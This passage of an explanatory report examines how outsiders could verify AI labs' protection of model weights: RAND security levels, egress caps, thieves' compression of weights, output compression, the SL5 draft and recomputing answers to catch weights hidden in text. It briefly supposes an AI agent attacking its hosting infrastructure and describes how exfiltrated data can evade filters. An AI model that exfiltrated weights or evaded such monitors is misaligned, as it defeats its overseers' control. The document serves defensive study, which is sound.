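# Designing AI lab security so that outsiders can check its key protections

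## What can an outsider confirm about an AI lab's security?

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the developers of the most capable models guard them closely. An insurer or regulator may want to know how well a company in its own country protects its weights, and a government may want to know the same about a company in a rival country. Verifiable security is the part of a developer's protection that such an outsider, the verifier, can check without taking the word of the inspected party. The inspected party is the developer, together with its government when the verifier is another state.

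RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why weights are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits.

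Stealing a model's weights means copying them, which leaves the developer's files unchanged and the model still answering customers. Inspectors of nuclear material can weigh what is in a store and compare the result with the records, so they have some chance of noticing a theft. An inspector checking a developer's files for stolen weights would find nothing missing. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press coverage of a Meta model that leaked online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in early 2024. There would be no such coverage if a thief kept the copy private.

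The thief may be an intruder or an insider. An intruder has to gain access through a software flaw, a stolen password or a break-in, so at some point he does something abnormal that a defender could in principle notice. An insider already has access, so the record of his theft can look like ordinary work. He may be disgruntled, or he may have been bribed, blackmailed or placed in the job to steal. An intruder who uses an employee's credentials looks like that employee. AI systems are a newer possible threat, and an AI agent with legitimate permissions would have an insider's advantages. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a ranking of security work drawn from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, lists studying cases where an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it among the most cost-effective tasks.

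### Presence of a control, absence of a compromise

A developer would struggle to prove to a sceptic that nobody has ever compromised its weights, where a compromise is any unauthorised access, noticed or not. The files themselves are no help, and logs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a developer could have a clean log after either no intrusion or a very skilled one. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (long-running intrusions by well-resourced groups, often states) go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts it consulted added that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of never became public.

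Everyone agreed that a Microsoft signing key had been stolen, but Microsoft could not establish how. In 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) linked to the Chinese government, used the key to forge proof of identity and get into the official email accounts of many of the senior American officials who manage relations with Beijing. Microsoft first said that a system crash in April 2021 had left the key in a crash dump (a snapshot of memory), that staff had moved the dump to the ordinary corporate network, and that the group had reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had reconstructed this account without logs containing specific evidence of the theft, which it admitted it lacked because of its log-retention policies (Security Affairs, *Chinese cyberspies obtained Microsoft signing key from Windows crash dump*). In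 March 2024 the company added that its investigation had not found the key in a crash dump (TechTarget, *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*). The next month the Board concluded that Microsoft "does not know how or when" the group got the key (reproduced in The Stack).

The parallel with keys is imperfect because frontier weights run to terabytes, while a key fits in a few lines of text. RAND expects the weights' size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. That is a good reason to control the volume of outgoing data from now on, but it does not help a developer prove that past traffic contained no stolen weights.

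The developer being inspected keeps the logs, so an outsider sees only what its systems recorded and what its staff chose to hand over. A company that has lost control of its model weights, or a state that has secretly moved a copy to a second site, has the most reason to alter those records.

It is easier for an outsider to confirm that a security control is present than that a model's weights have never been copied. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* separates positive claims about a program, such as that it is dependable, from negative ones, such as that its code contains no weakness of a given kind. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the basic challenges of verifying AI agreements. The imbalance is extreme for weights. To confirm that nobody has copied them,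 an inspector would have to rule out every route out of the company on every day since training began, including routes that no defender has thought of. An inspector with the right instrument can test on the spot whether a particular cable can currently carry more than a set number of bits per second. The inspector must also confirm that there is no second cable, which is a negative claim, but can do so by checking the walls of the room.

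An outsider can confirm only a limited amount by checking a lab's security controls. A control that works today does nothing about a copy that left the lab last year, and it restricts only the routes it covers. Arms-control negotiators have long accepted similar limits. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who testified in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He still defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because he considered its successive layers of procedures sufficient.

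### Four tests of a checkable control

Some security controls are much easier for outsiders to check than others. To convince a suspicious verifier, a control should first of all rest on a simple physical or cryptographic property, such as a data line that can carry only a limited amount or a signature that nobody can produce without the key. An inspector cannot fully check a large, complex system, because nobody can read every line of it or know how all the lines interact. RAND, writing from the defender's side, reaches a similar conclusion. For systems that must withstand leading state hackers, it does not trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and wants the security assumptions implemented in hardware.

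The control should also hold even if an intruder already controls the network behind it. A verifier cannot establish that the network is free of intruders, because that is a negative claim, so they cannot establish the strength of a control that depends on it being so.

The verifier should also be able to check the control without learning things that would help a thief. Harack and colleagues treat this tension between transparency and security as fundamental to verification. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers could use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. An AI developer that has to show inspectors a full plan of its defences has good reason for a similar commercial worry.

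Finally, the control should stay in force between inspections, or at least leave evidence when somebody disables it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) warn that AI systems change constantly, so an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Applying the tests to three ordinary measures shows the differences: a hardware limit on how much data can leave per unit of time (an egress cap), a software firewall rule that blocks large outbound transfers, and a policy that all staff take security training.

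| Test | Hardware egress cap | Software firewall rule | Staff-training policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physical or cryptographic basis | Yes: the device cannot pass data faster than a set rate | No: one setting among thousands, in a large body of code | No: it depends on what people remember and choose to do |
| Holds on a compromised network | Yes, provided nobody can raise the limit over the network | No: an intruder with administrator rights can rewrite it | Hardly: training may stop an intruder's first trick, but not what he does once inside |
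| Checkable without secrets | Mostly: an inspector can measure the rate with dummy data | Poorly: the full rule set amounts to a map of the network | Yes: slides and attendance lists are of little use to a thief |
| In force between visits | Only with seals, cameras or similar against swapping and bypass | No: an administrator can change it minutes after the inspector leaves | Unknown: attendance is on record, behaviour is not |

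The cap comes out best, but a limiter that staff can unplug at night gives little assurance to a verifier who visits twice a year. The training policy is easy to inspect, but a verifier learns almost nothing from doing so. Training and firewalls are still worthwhile, even though confirming that they are in place gives a verifier little information. RAND's recommendations include staff training and commercial network security from the lowest level up, and both may well stop more thefts in practice than more exotic controls. A control can also pass every test and still do little good if a thief has another way out.

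Three kinds of control come close to being checkable by outsiders. An egress cap limits how fast data can leave the weight enclave, the isolated part of a data centre where weights are unencrypted. Multi-party authorisation uses technical means to block an action, such as exporting weights, until two or more people consent. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which firmware and code a machine has loaded. It comes from confidential computing, in which a processor runs code in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read.

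### The RAND scale

All three appear in RAND's 2024 report, which also introduced most of the field's vocabulary. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, senior staff at frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. From the interviews and the literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. These include unpatched software, guessed passwords, wiretaps, tampering with suppliers, bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by operational capacity and scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 to 5. They assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it counters. Eight of the vectors were likely out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for the two strongest,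 which are mostly states.

| Level | Attackers it should likely stop | Some of the measures RAND adds there |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access logs; multifactor log-in |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorisation; restricted software interfaces to the weights; two independent security layers |
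| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware-enforced limits on output rate; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

This scale only considers insiders from SL3 up, so a developer that truthfully claims SL2 has claimed nothing about its own staff, even though RAND calls insider threats one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Each level has a definition, which is that attackers of a certain strength will probably fail, and a benchmark, which is a list of measures. An outsider can check the measures, but whether they deliver the outcome is a judgement, and RAND's experts disagreed about it more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously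 hinder the top state operations. The experts were also sharply divided over rate limits on systems with access to the weights. Some considered them extremely useful protection with little disruption to legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and ruinous to that work. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

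RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach at the time. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing for key AI components, audit protocols for AI companies and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among the ten most important pieces of work still to be done. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. This conflict of interest affects the hardware items less than the audit protocols.

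### Who does the checking

The most likely verifier in the near term is a private auditor. Brundage and colleagues, who want such audits to become routine, describe four levels of assurance, ranked by how much deception each could withstand. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with a system and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they spend months, interview staff and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. These two levels catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch fraud. The third involves years of continuous access and would expose most concealment, though not a compromised hardware supply chain or collusion among several parties. Only the fourth, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", is meant for an inspected party that will cheat wherever it can.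 It involves unannounced inspections, several independent teams, destructive testing of hardware samples and hardware attestation. In January 2026 they rated the fourth level infeasible, but possibly achievable by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

How much of this verifiers need depends on who they are. Domestic auditors and regulators work under the same law as the company. Executives who lie to them may end up in court, and employees who know the truth can come forward. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect domestic developers to be less capable adversaries than states and more law-abiding, and MIRI's *Summary* of their paper adds that some of the tools they discuss would be overkill domestically. Auditors' weak point is independence, since the company they inspect usually pays them, so Brundage and colleagues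 want the money to come from elsewhere at the higher levels.

A rival state has none of these advantages. It would be inspecting a government as well as a developer, and that government's intelligence service could alter equipment, coach witnesses and prepare rooms before the inspectors arrived. The rival therefore needs the strongest evidence. But SL5 is meant to keep out the most capable states, including the rival, so a developer would be least willing to show it its defences. An international inspectorate would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because inspectors may still be loyal to their own countries. Controls that reveal nothing beyond their own operation are most valuable in this setting.

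Scher and Thiergart argue that a rival state might want to check another country's weight security in order to verify a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, but their argument does not depend on that view. Suppose two countries agree to limit what their models may do, or to run safety checks alongside them. To verify this, each side must know of every running copy of the other's model and confirm that the checks apply to each one, because a single undeclared copy is enough to defeat the agreement.

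They consider several ways to account for copies of the weights. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but those chips may not be secure enough. It could route a small, indispensable part of each calculation through one monitored site, which they regard as speculative. Governments could put nearly all the world's AI chips under control, which would be very hard to complete. They find it most promising to keep the weights at a few monitored sites and make sure they never leave, which requires very strong security that another party can verify.

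A lab's security must also resist insiders. For a developer, these are employees who might betray it, but the other side of a treaty must also count the developer itself and the government of the country where the data centre stands. Requiring two employees to approve any export of weights guards against one of them betraying the company, but not against both following orders. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest international collaboration on the security of the sites, probably with continuous monitoring. They rate this approach as moderately feasible, with one to five years of work, but warn that protection against the most capable states could take many years. They think that if the weights leak before then, it may never again be possible to monitor how the model is used.

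## How does a cap on outbound data protect weights?

A model's weights are enormous compared with its answers, which are usually a few kilobytes of text. A developer can therefore keep the weights in an enclave whose outgoing connection is fast enough to send answers but far too slow to send the weights. A cap would not protect a customer list or a year of an executive's email, because a cap low enough to stop that theft would also stop everyone's work.

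Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB can leave a data centre, a thief cannot take more than 10 GB of anything. The limit stays the same however he gained access, even if he found an unknown software flaw, bribed an administrator or took over every machine in the enclave. The cap does not stop him from carrying out a hard drive.

### The arithmetic

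Four numbers determine how long a theft takes:

time to steal = (weight size ÷ compression factor) ÷ (cap × share of the cap the thief can use)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only a share of the line's capacity, because the line also carries legitimate traffic. That share is even smaller if he has to hide the stolen data inside the model's ordinary answers.

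Suppose a thief is stealing 1 TB of weights and can use the line's full capacity. The last column of the table assumes that defenders have a 1% chance of noticing the thief each day. The constant daily chance is an assumption from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

| Cap | Thief's compression | Time to steal 1 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
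|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | None | About 12 days | 89% |
| 1 MB per second | Tenfold | About 1.2 days | 99% |
| 10 kB per second | None | About 3.2 years | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 kB per second | Tenfold | About 116 days | 31% |

Brown and colleagues use much the same formula for a thief who has taken over a server that answers customers and smuggles the weights out in answers to accounts he controls. The denominator is the output each account receives per day, times the number of accounts, times the fraction of each answer that can hold hidden data. The thief's chance of success is (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days he needs. Doubling T squares that chance, so 31% becomes about 10%. The formula simplifies by treating p as constant. A thief who has gone unnoticed for a month is probably good at hiding, so his chance of getting through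 the second month is better than the formula implies.

A cap of 10 kB per second lets out 864 MB a day, or roughly 140 million English words. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) calculates that sending out GPT-4's weights, at 2 TB, would take 2,000 days under a cap of 1 GB a day. Such a limit would be too low for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though a research team could probably work within it.

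If a cap slows a theft to three years, the stolen model is three years out of date by the time the thief has all of it. When the theft would take only 12 days, the cap helps only if defenders are watching for it during that time. Caps therefore usually appear alongside monitoring. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for instance, recommends them as a complement to checking a model's answers for hidden data, and mentions that Anthropic already uses a cap.

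### Lifetime output against model size

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argued that a cap might be workable even for a model that serves the public. If all the text a model produces over its working life takes up less data than its weights, a developer could set a lifetime limit on outgoing data that is smaller than the weights and still serve every customer. Even a thief in full control of the servers could not send out all the weights within that limit.

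His estimate concerns a developer's most powerful model. A developer that expected to run a model on vastly more text than it saw in training would have done better to spend more on training. So the tokens a model processes in use should exceed its training tokens by a factor of ten or a hundred at most, and may fall well short of them. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule for how best to divide a training budget, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter (a parameter is a single weight). From this he concluded that a model might process about as many tokens in use as it has parameters.

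That last step is generous, because at the top of his range a model would process between 200 and 2,000 tokens for every parameter. The two are similar only towards the bottom of the range or after deductions, of which he listed several. Most tokens a model processes are probably input, which never has to leave the enclave. Users seldom need to see a model's intermediate reasoning, or the rejected drafts when it writes several answers and picks the best. Staff who run the model on a huge scale could work on machines next to the enclave, with a separate limit on what leaves those machines. The developer could also compress whatever must go out, perhaps a hundredfold, though he called himself "radically uncertain" about that.

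He thought these measures might let a developer send out somewhat less data than the weights contain. He put about 25% on a cap cheaply ensuring that nobody can take the weights without getting past the building's physical security, and about 60% on caps and compression being a useful defence without any guarantee. These percentages are one informed person's guess. He wrote that he was no security expert and that the post took about four hours, on top of 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion.

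The argument is weaker for cheaper models, as he acknowledged. Companies train some models to answer enormous volumes of requests at low cost, and these produce far more text than they have parameters. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, both weaken and strengthen the argument. They use so much computation per answer that developers have a reason to make them smaller, and smaller models are quicker to steal. But most of the extra text they produce is reasoning, which doesn't have to be sent out.

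### When a day's text is as large as the model

For the biggest public services, a cap may delay the theft of weights by only days. Roy Rinberg, the lead author of the paper on compressing answers, estimated in a blog post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. At those sizes, a cap high enough to serve customers would delay a thief by about one day.

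Rinberg's estimate of OpenAI's daily output starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or a trillion a day. At Rinberg's 2 bytes per token, that is 2 TB a day, but he gives 500 GB, which looks like a slip. He then halves the figure to count only output tokens and multiplies it by four to scale from OpenRouter to OpenAI. Done correctly, these steps give 4 TB. But half is probably too high a share for output, as he says. A commenter on the post thought a tenth was plausible from OpenRouter's numbers, which would give 0.8 TB. His round figure of 1 TB is therefore reasonable, although his calculation doesn't support it.

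The same commenter offered newer estimates, and Rinberg largely agreed with them. Google processed about 500 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and about a quadrillion in July. If a tenth of July's tokens were output, spread over ten data centres, each centre would have sent out about 700 GB a day. At the same rate of growth, each would have been sending 16 times as much by early 2026. On model size, the commenter cited Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4 and 6 trillion for Grok 5. Three trillion parameters take up 1.5 to 3 TB, depending on how precisely the developer stores each number. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 of securing "multi-terabyte" weights. The commenter estimated 1 to 10 TB for a model, and 1 to 10 TB a day for the output of a single data centre.

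These figures are all outsiders' guesses from scattered public statements. A thief using all the allowed bandwidth would need between two and a half hours and ten days to steal the weights, depending on where a company falls in the two ranges. The figures also count only text. Brown and colleagues include scenarios in which the average user also generates an image a day, listens to half an hour of synthetic speech, or talks to an avatar on live video, and each of these would force the developer to raise the cap.

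A verifier should add up the outbound caps at every site that holds the model. The developer sets the cap separately at each site, so if ten data centres share the traffic equally, each needs only a tenth of the capacity, and a thief who has broken into one of them needs ten times as long to copy the weights. But each site that answers customers needs a complete copy of the weights, so a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish as fast as if one site carried all the traffic. Sites that the same staff run with the same software will often share the same weaknesses. To justify a lower total, the developer would have to show that a break-in at one site cannot lead to the others, which is a negative claim and hard to confirm.

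A thief who took the whole line for 24 hours would surely be noticed, as another commenter suggested to Rinberg, because every request to OpenAI would fail. A patient thief would use only the spare capacity. The line has to be wide enough for the busiest hour, so it is partly idle for much of the day. If average traffic is 60% of the cap, the thief can use the other 40% without delaying any answers, and a theft that would take one day on the full line takes two and a half. The developer can reduce the spare capacity by limiting the daily total while allowing short bursts. It can also set an alarm for a line that runs full at four in the morning, though an intruder who controls the network may be able to switch the alarm off.

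An outage also deters less when the theft is short. Rinberg notes that a thief who can take the whole model in a single operation does not care whether the defenders catch him, because the weights are gone before they can respond. If the theft takes three hours, the company has three hours to recognize that a theft is causing the outage and cut the connection. Under a treaty, the thief may even be the inspected party, which can tell its customers that the service is down for maintenance. A verifier who wants a guarantee should therefore assume that the thief can use 100% of the cap, because any lower figure depends on somebody noticing the theft and acting.

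Caps do little to protect small files, even valuable ones. Developers often adapt a model to a special purpose by training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, which may be only 100 MB. Rinberg calculates that a thief could steal the adapter in 2.4 hours at 1 GB of outgoing traffic a day.

### How small can a thief make the weights?

Developers already compress weights by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which makes models cheaper to run. Brown and colleagues put the limit of good conventional methods at about fourfold, because the compressed model still has to run quickly. A thief could compress the weights further, because he doesn't need the stolen copy to run quickly and can spend time and money repairing it even if it is badly degraded.

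To test how far weights can be compressed, researchers split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a list of typical patterns, so only the pattern's number has to be sent. They did the same with the remaining error, up to four times. Then, as a thief might, they rebuilt the weights from the list and trained the damaged model a little further.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it with further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 7 trillion used in its original training. The repaired model lost only 1.6% in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. As a control, they gave the same training to a network of random weights, which scored no better than chance, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from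 the compressed weights. They describe the compression as 16-fold, but their other figures imply a starting point of 16 bits per parameter, which makes it nearer 14-fold.

The evidence for larger models is thinner. Qwen2-7B, compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter and repaired with only 50 million tokens, scored 48.5% on the same exam. A copy made with a leading conventional method scored 34.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so neither copy would be very useful to a thief. For Llama-3-70B, a larger open model from Meta, Brown and colleagues measured how much the compressed weights differed from the originals. The error stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter, so they suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible. Weights that are close to the originals on average do not guarantee a working model, and none of these models is anywhere near frontier size. Still, larger models looked easier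 to compress in their data, which would weaken the protection from a data cap if the trend continues.

The compression factor also depends on how many bits per parameter the weights already use. The estimate of 1.5 to 3 TB for a model with 3 trillion parameters assumes 4 or 8 bits each. At 1.15 bits, the same model takes up about 430 GB, which is 3.5 to 7 times smaller rather than 16. At 0.1 bits, it would take up less than 40 GB and could be sent out in about ten hours at 1 MB per second, or in six weeks at 10 kB per second. A verifier would do better to ask for the number of parameters than the file size, and to assume far fewer bits per parameter than anyone has yet demonstrated.

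A thief could also use the developer's own machines to train a smaller imitation of the model and steal that instead. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thought this training would be very hard to hide because it would tie up many processors for a long time.

Developers can make piecemeal theft harder by rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. If the developer does this often, pieces stolen on different days will not fit together unless the thief undoes the shuffling each time. Brown and colleagues examined this defence and two others: making weights harder to compress and planting hidden marks that identify a leaked copy. They found the marks the most attractive because they take few resources and are fairly robust, but the marks help only after the weights have been stolen.

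### Shrinking the answers

The developer can also compress the model's answers before sending them out. If every answer takes up a tenth of the space, the cap can be ten times lower and stealing the weights takes ten times as long. Text is generally easier to compress than weights, so this should favour the defender. But if the thief also compresses the weights tenfold, the theft takes as long as it would if neither side used compression.

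Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested three ways of compressing a model's answers, one of which is lossless. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so if the sender and the receiver both run the same small model, the sender has to transmit only what the small model could not have predicted. A token to which the small model assigned a 50% probability takes one bit, and a token with a probability near 100% takes almost none. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and adapters they had trained on ten topics from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Mistral alone reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Adding the right adapter reduced it to 9%, and adding one chosen automatically from the user's prompt reduced it to 10%.

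They also had the model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the size to between 3% and 4%, compared with about 7% without the rewrite. The user receives the shorter version. Choosing the most compressible of several answers lowered accuracy by at most a few points, but they did not measure whether the shorter answers were as clear or as useful to someone trying to learn.

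The most extreme method resembles the game of twenty questions. Haiku, the small model in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attempts a problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus, the large model, answers them inside the enclave, and Haiku revises its attempt. Only the ten answers have to leave the enclave, at one bit each. The questions don't have to be sent out, because a copy of Haiku inside the enclave generates the same ones when given the same prompt. Ten bits are between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer from Opus.

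| Method | Compressed size | What the user gets | Rinberg's time to steal 1 TB, with 1 TB of text a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | The original answer | 1 day |
| Shared small model | 9% to 18% | The original answer | 5 to 10 days |
| Short rewrite, then shared small model | 3% to 4% | A terser version | About 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | The small model's revised attempt | 250 days, if it worked every time |

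The evidence for the last row is much weaker than for the others. Among problems that Haiku got wrong and a larger model got right, the ten answers rescued between 23% and 72% on easier tests and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions without help from Opus. On school word problems, Haiku rescued 19% alone and 23% with Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it rescued 6.5% alone and 7.9% with Opus. On competition mathematics it did better alone. So most of the gain seems to come from making Haiku check its work, and little from the ten bits. The set-up also favoured the method, because Opus could see the correct solution when it answered, and in real use nobody would have the solution yet.

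In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, writing a hundred questions worked little better than writing ten. The paper did not test open-ended work such as advice or drafting, where there is no single right answer to ask about. Rinberg says in the paper that the scheme is not ready for production.

Rinberg and colleagues propose using these methods in layers, with tighter caps on more capable models. The strongest model would send out only yes-or-no answers, and a weaker gateway model outside its enclave would write the full text that the user reads. Greenblatt described a similar layout in 2024, in which an inner data centre generates and compresses answers and an outer one unpacks them with a weaker model. He suggested that GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 could do the unpacking for GPT-5. In both designs, the gateway has to be a model whose theft the developer could tolerate. If the developer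 considers every model above a certain level too dangerous to lose, a gateway above that level needs the same tight cap, and layering has no benefit.

The shared-model method also works only if the small models on both sides compute exactly the same probabilities. Two machines running the same model can differ slightly because of rounding, hardware or the way they group requests, and a single mismatch can garble the rest of the message. Identical hardware and software on both sides would avoid this, but a general solution for machines that differ is still an open problem, according to Rinberg and colleagues. For the question-asking method, the gateway could send its questions in through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, so that the outgoing traffic remains ten bits.

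### The SL5 Standard's hard cap

A public service has to send out whatever its customers request, but the most detailed published requirement for a cap is meant for a different situation. It appears in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what a developer would need to reach the top of RAND's scale. This preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose working groups include security engineers from frontier AI companies.

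The SL5 draft puts the weights in enclaves inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave contains only systems that need the weights, such as those for training or running the model, and they run only code that the developer has tested and signed. The cap is in requirement SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", a label from the American government's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue calls for organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test regularly whether they can, but lets them choose the method. The SL5 draft specifies a physical limit on the outgoing bandwidth of each weight enclave. Hardware enforces this limit, so it holds even when nobody detects an exfiltration attempt. The draft also includes monitoring and searches for hidden data.

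The draft gives no figure for the cap. Each organisation is to set its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that theft becomes "infeasible within acceptable time scales". Two developers could both claim to meet the requirement even if one's cap were a thousand times higher than the other's. A verifier would therefore have to ask for the actual rate and the compression factor the developer assumed when choosing it.

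Thiergart and colleagues state that the requirement assumes the models are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where this is not true, the developer needs other controls. The assumption looks doubtful for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but the draft's main use case is a lab that is close to fully automating its own AI research and would get most of a model's value from internal work. RAND's experts may have disagreed so sharply about rate limits partly because they had different uses in mind.

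The assumption could fail even for internal work. Under the draft, AI models run their research experiments outside the weight enclaves, so all the code and instructions they write for those experiments must leave through the capped connection. Thousands of AI agents working around the clock might fill it. To reduce this traffic, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave. A strong model could also send out only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

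The cap most hinders training that spans several sites. Each weight enclave has to be in a single building, and the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Sites that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, and a full update can be as large as the model. The cap is meant to block outgoing transfers of that size. At 1 MB per second, sending one 1 TB update would take about 12 days, and a training run needs many exchanges.

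Data above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across sites infeasible, or force developers to do it very differently. They speculate that sites could, for example, use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and exchange updates once a day on physical media. They invite other proposals for training under this constraint, and list as an open question whether long-distance links can be secure against states at all, even with several encryption devices in a row.

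Physical transfers can also bypass the cap, because one case of drives can hold the whole model. If a developer relies on them, the safety of the weights depends on who may fill a drive, who holds the key to it and who watches it leave the building. A verifier cannot check these controls by measuring the speed of a network cable.

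## Can stolen weights leave inside the model's ordinary answers?

A cap limits the volume of outgoing data but not its content, so a thief who controls the servers that generate a model's answers could hide pieces of the weights in the text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, a team that includes an Anthropic employee, call the answers the one channel that a developer cannot easily restrict. They propose having a second, trusted machine recompute a random sample of the answers to check that the model would have written them.

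*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers a thief who has taken over the inference server, the machine that runs the model, and can alter any answer before it goes out. An accomplice outside poses as a customer, chooses the questions and collects the answers. The paper assumes that the thief cannot carry off a disk or use a side channel (an unintended path for information, such as the timing of replies or a machine's power draw), and that nothing leaves the data centre except in reply to an incoming message. The thief can therefore send the weights out only through the wording of the answers.

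A developer could try to catch the thief by reading the answers. Simple filters look for long strings of digits, and Karvonen's earlier proposal used a language model to flag unlikely wording. A careful thief can get past both by hiding information in the choice among many natural ways to phrase an answer. The paper cites a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. Roughly, if ordinary cryptography works at all, then for any practical filter there is some way of hiding data that the filter will miss. But the same theory implies that a thief whose text has to pass for the model's cannot hide more information than there is unpredictability in the model's honest text, so the defence is to make the honest text more predictable to the person checking it.

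### Recomputing the answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Even if "big" and "large" seem equally natural in a sentence, someone who has the model, the question and the seed can work out which one the model should have produced. The scheme therefore depends on the verifier knowing the seed, which Rinberg and colleagues think is feasible.

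The gateway between the inference server and the customers logs every question, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and code. An isolated verification server draws a random sample from the log. For each position in a logged answer, it calculates which token the model should have produced given everything before it. It doesn't generate its own answers for comparison, because a single different token would change the rest of the text. It can check all positions in one pass, which typically processes tokens 3 to 10 times faster than generating them.

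Even machines that haven't been tampered with sometimes give different answers to the same prompt and seed, because of the same rounding differences that can garble compressed answers. The sum (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. The difference rarely matters, but it can change which token comes out when the random number falls almost on the border between two. To see how often this happens, the team sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on the map had only one next token, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When the team ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on its own machine, 99.8% of the points had only one next token. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from conditions in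 a busy data centre.

The verification server allows for this variation by giving each token a score, which estimates how likely rounding differences alone would be to produce that token with that seed. Tokens above a chosen threshold count as safe. A token below it is labeled suspicious if it is among the model's most probable choices, for example the top eight, and dangerous if it is not. The team added this second check because the score is imperfect. In tests on their largest model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score.

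The scores lead to a limit on hidden data. If n tokens would pass the check at some position, the thief can convey at most log₂ n bits by choosing among them, so for a whole answer:

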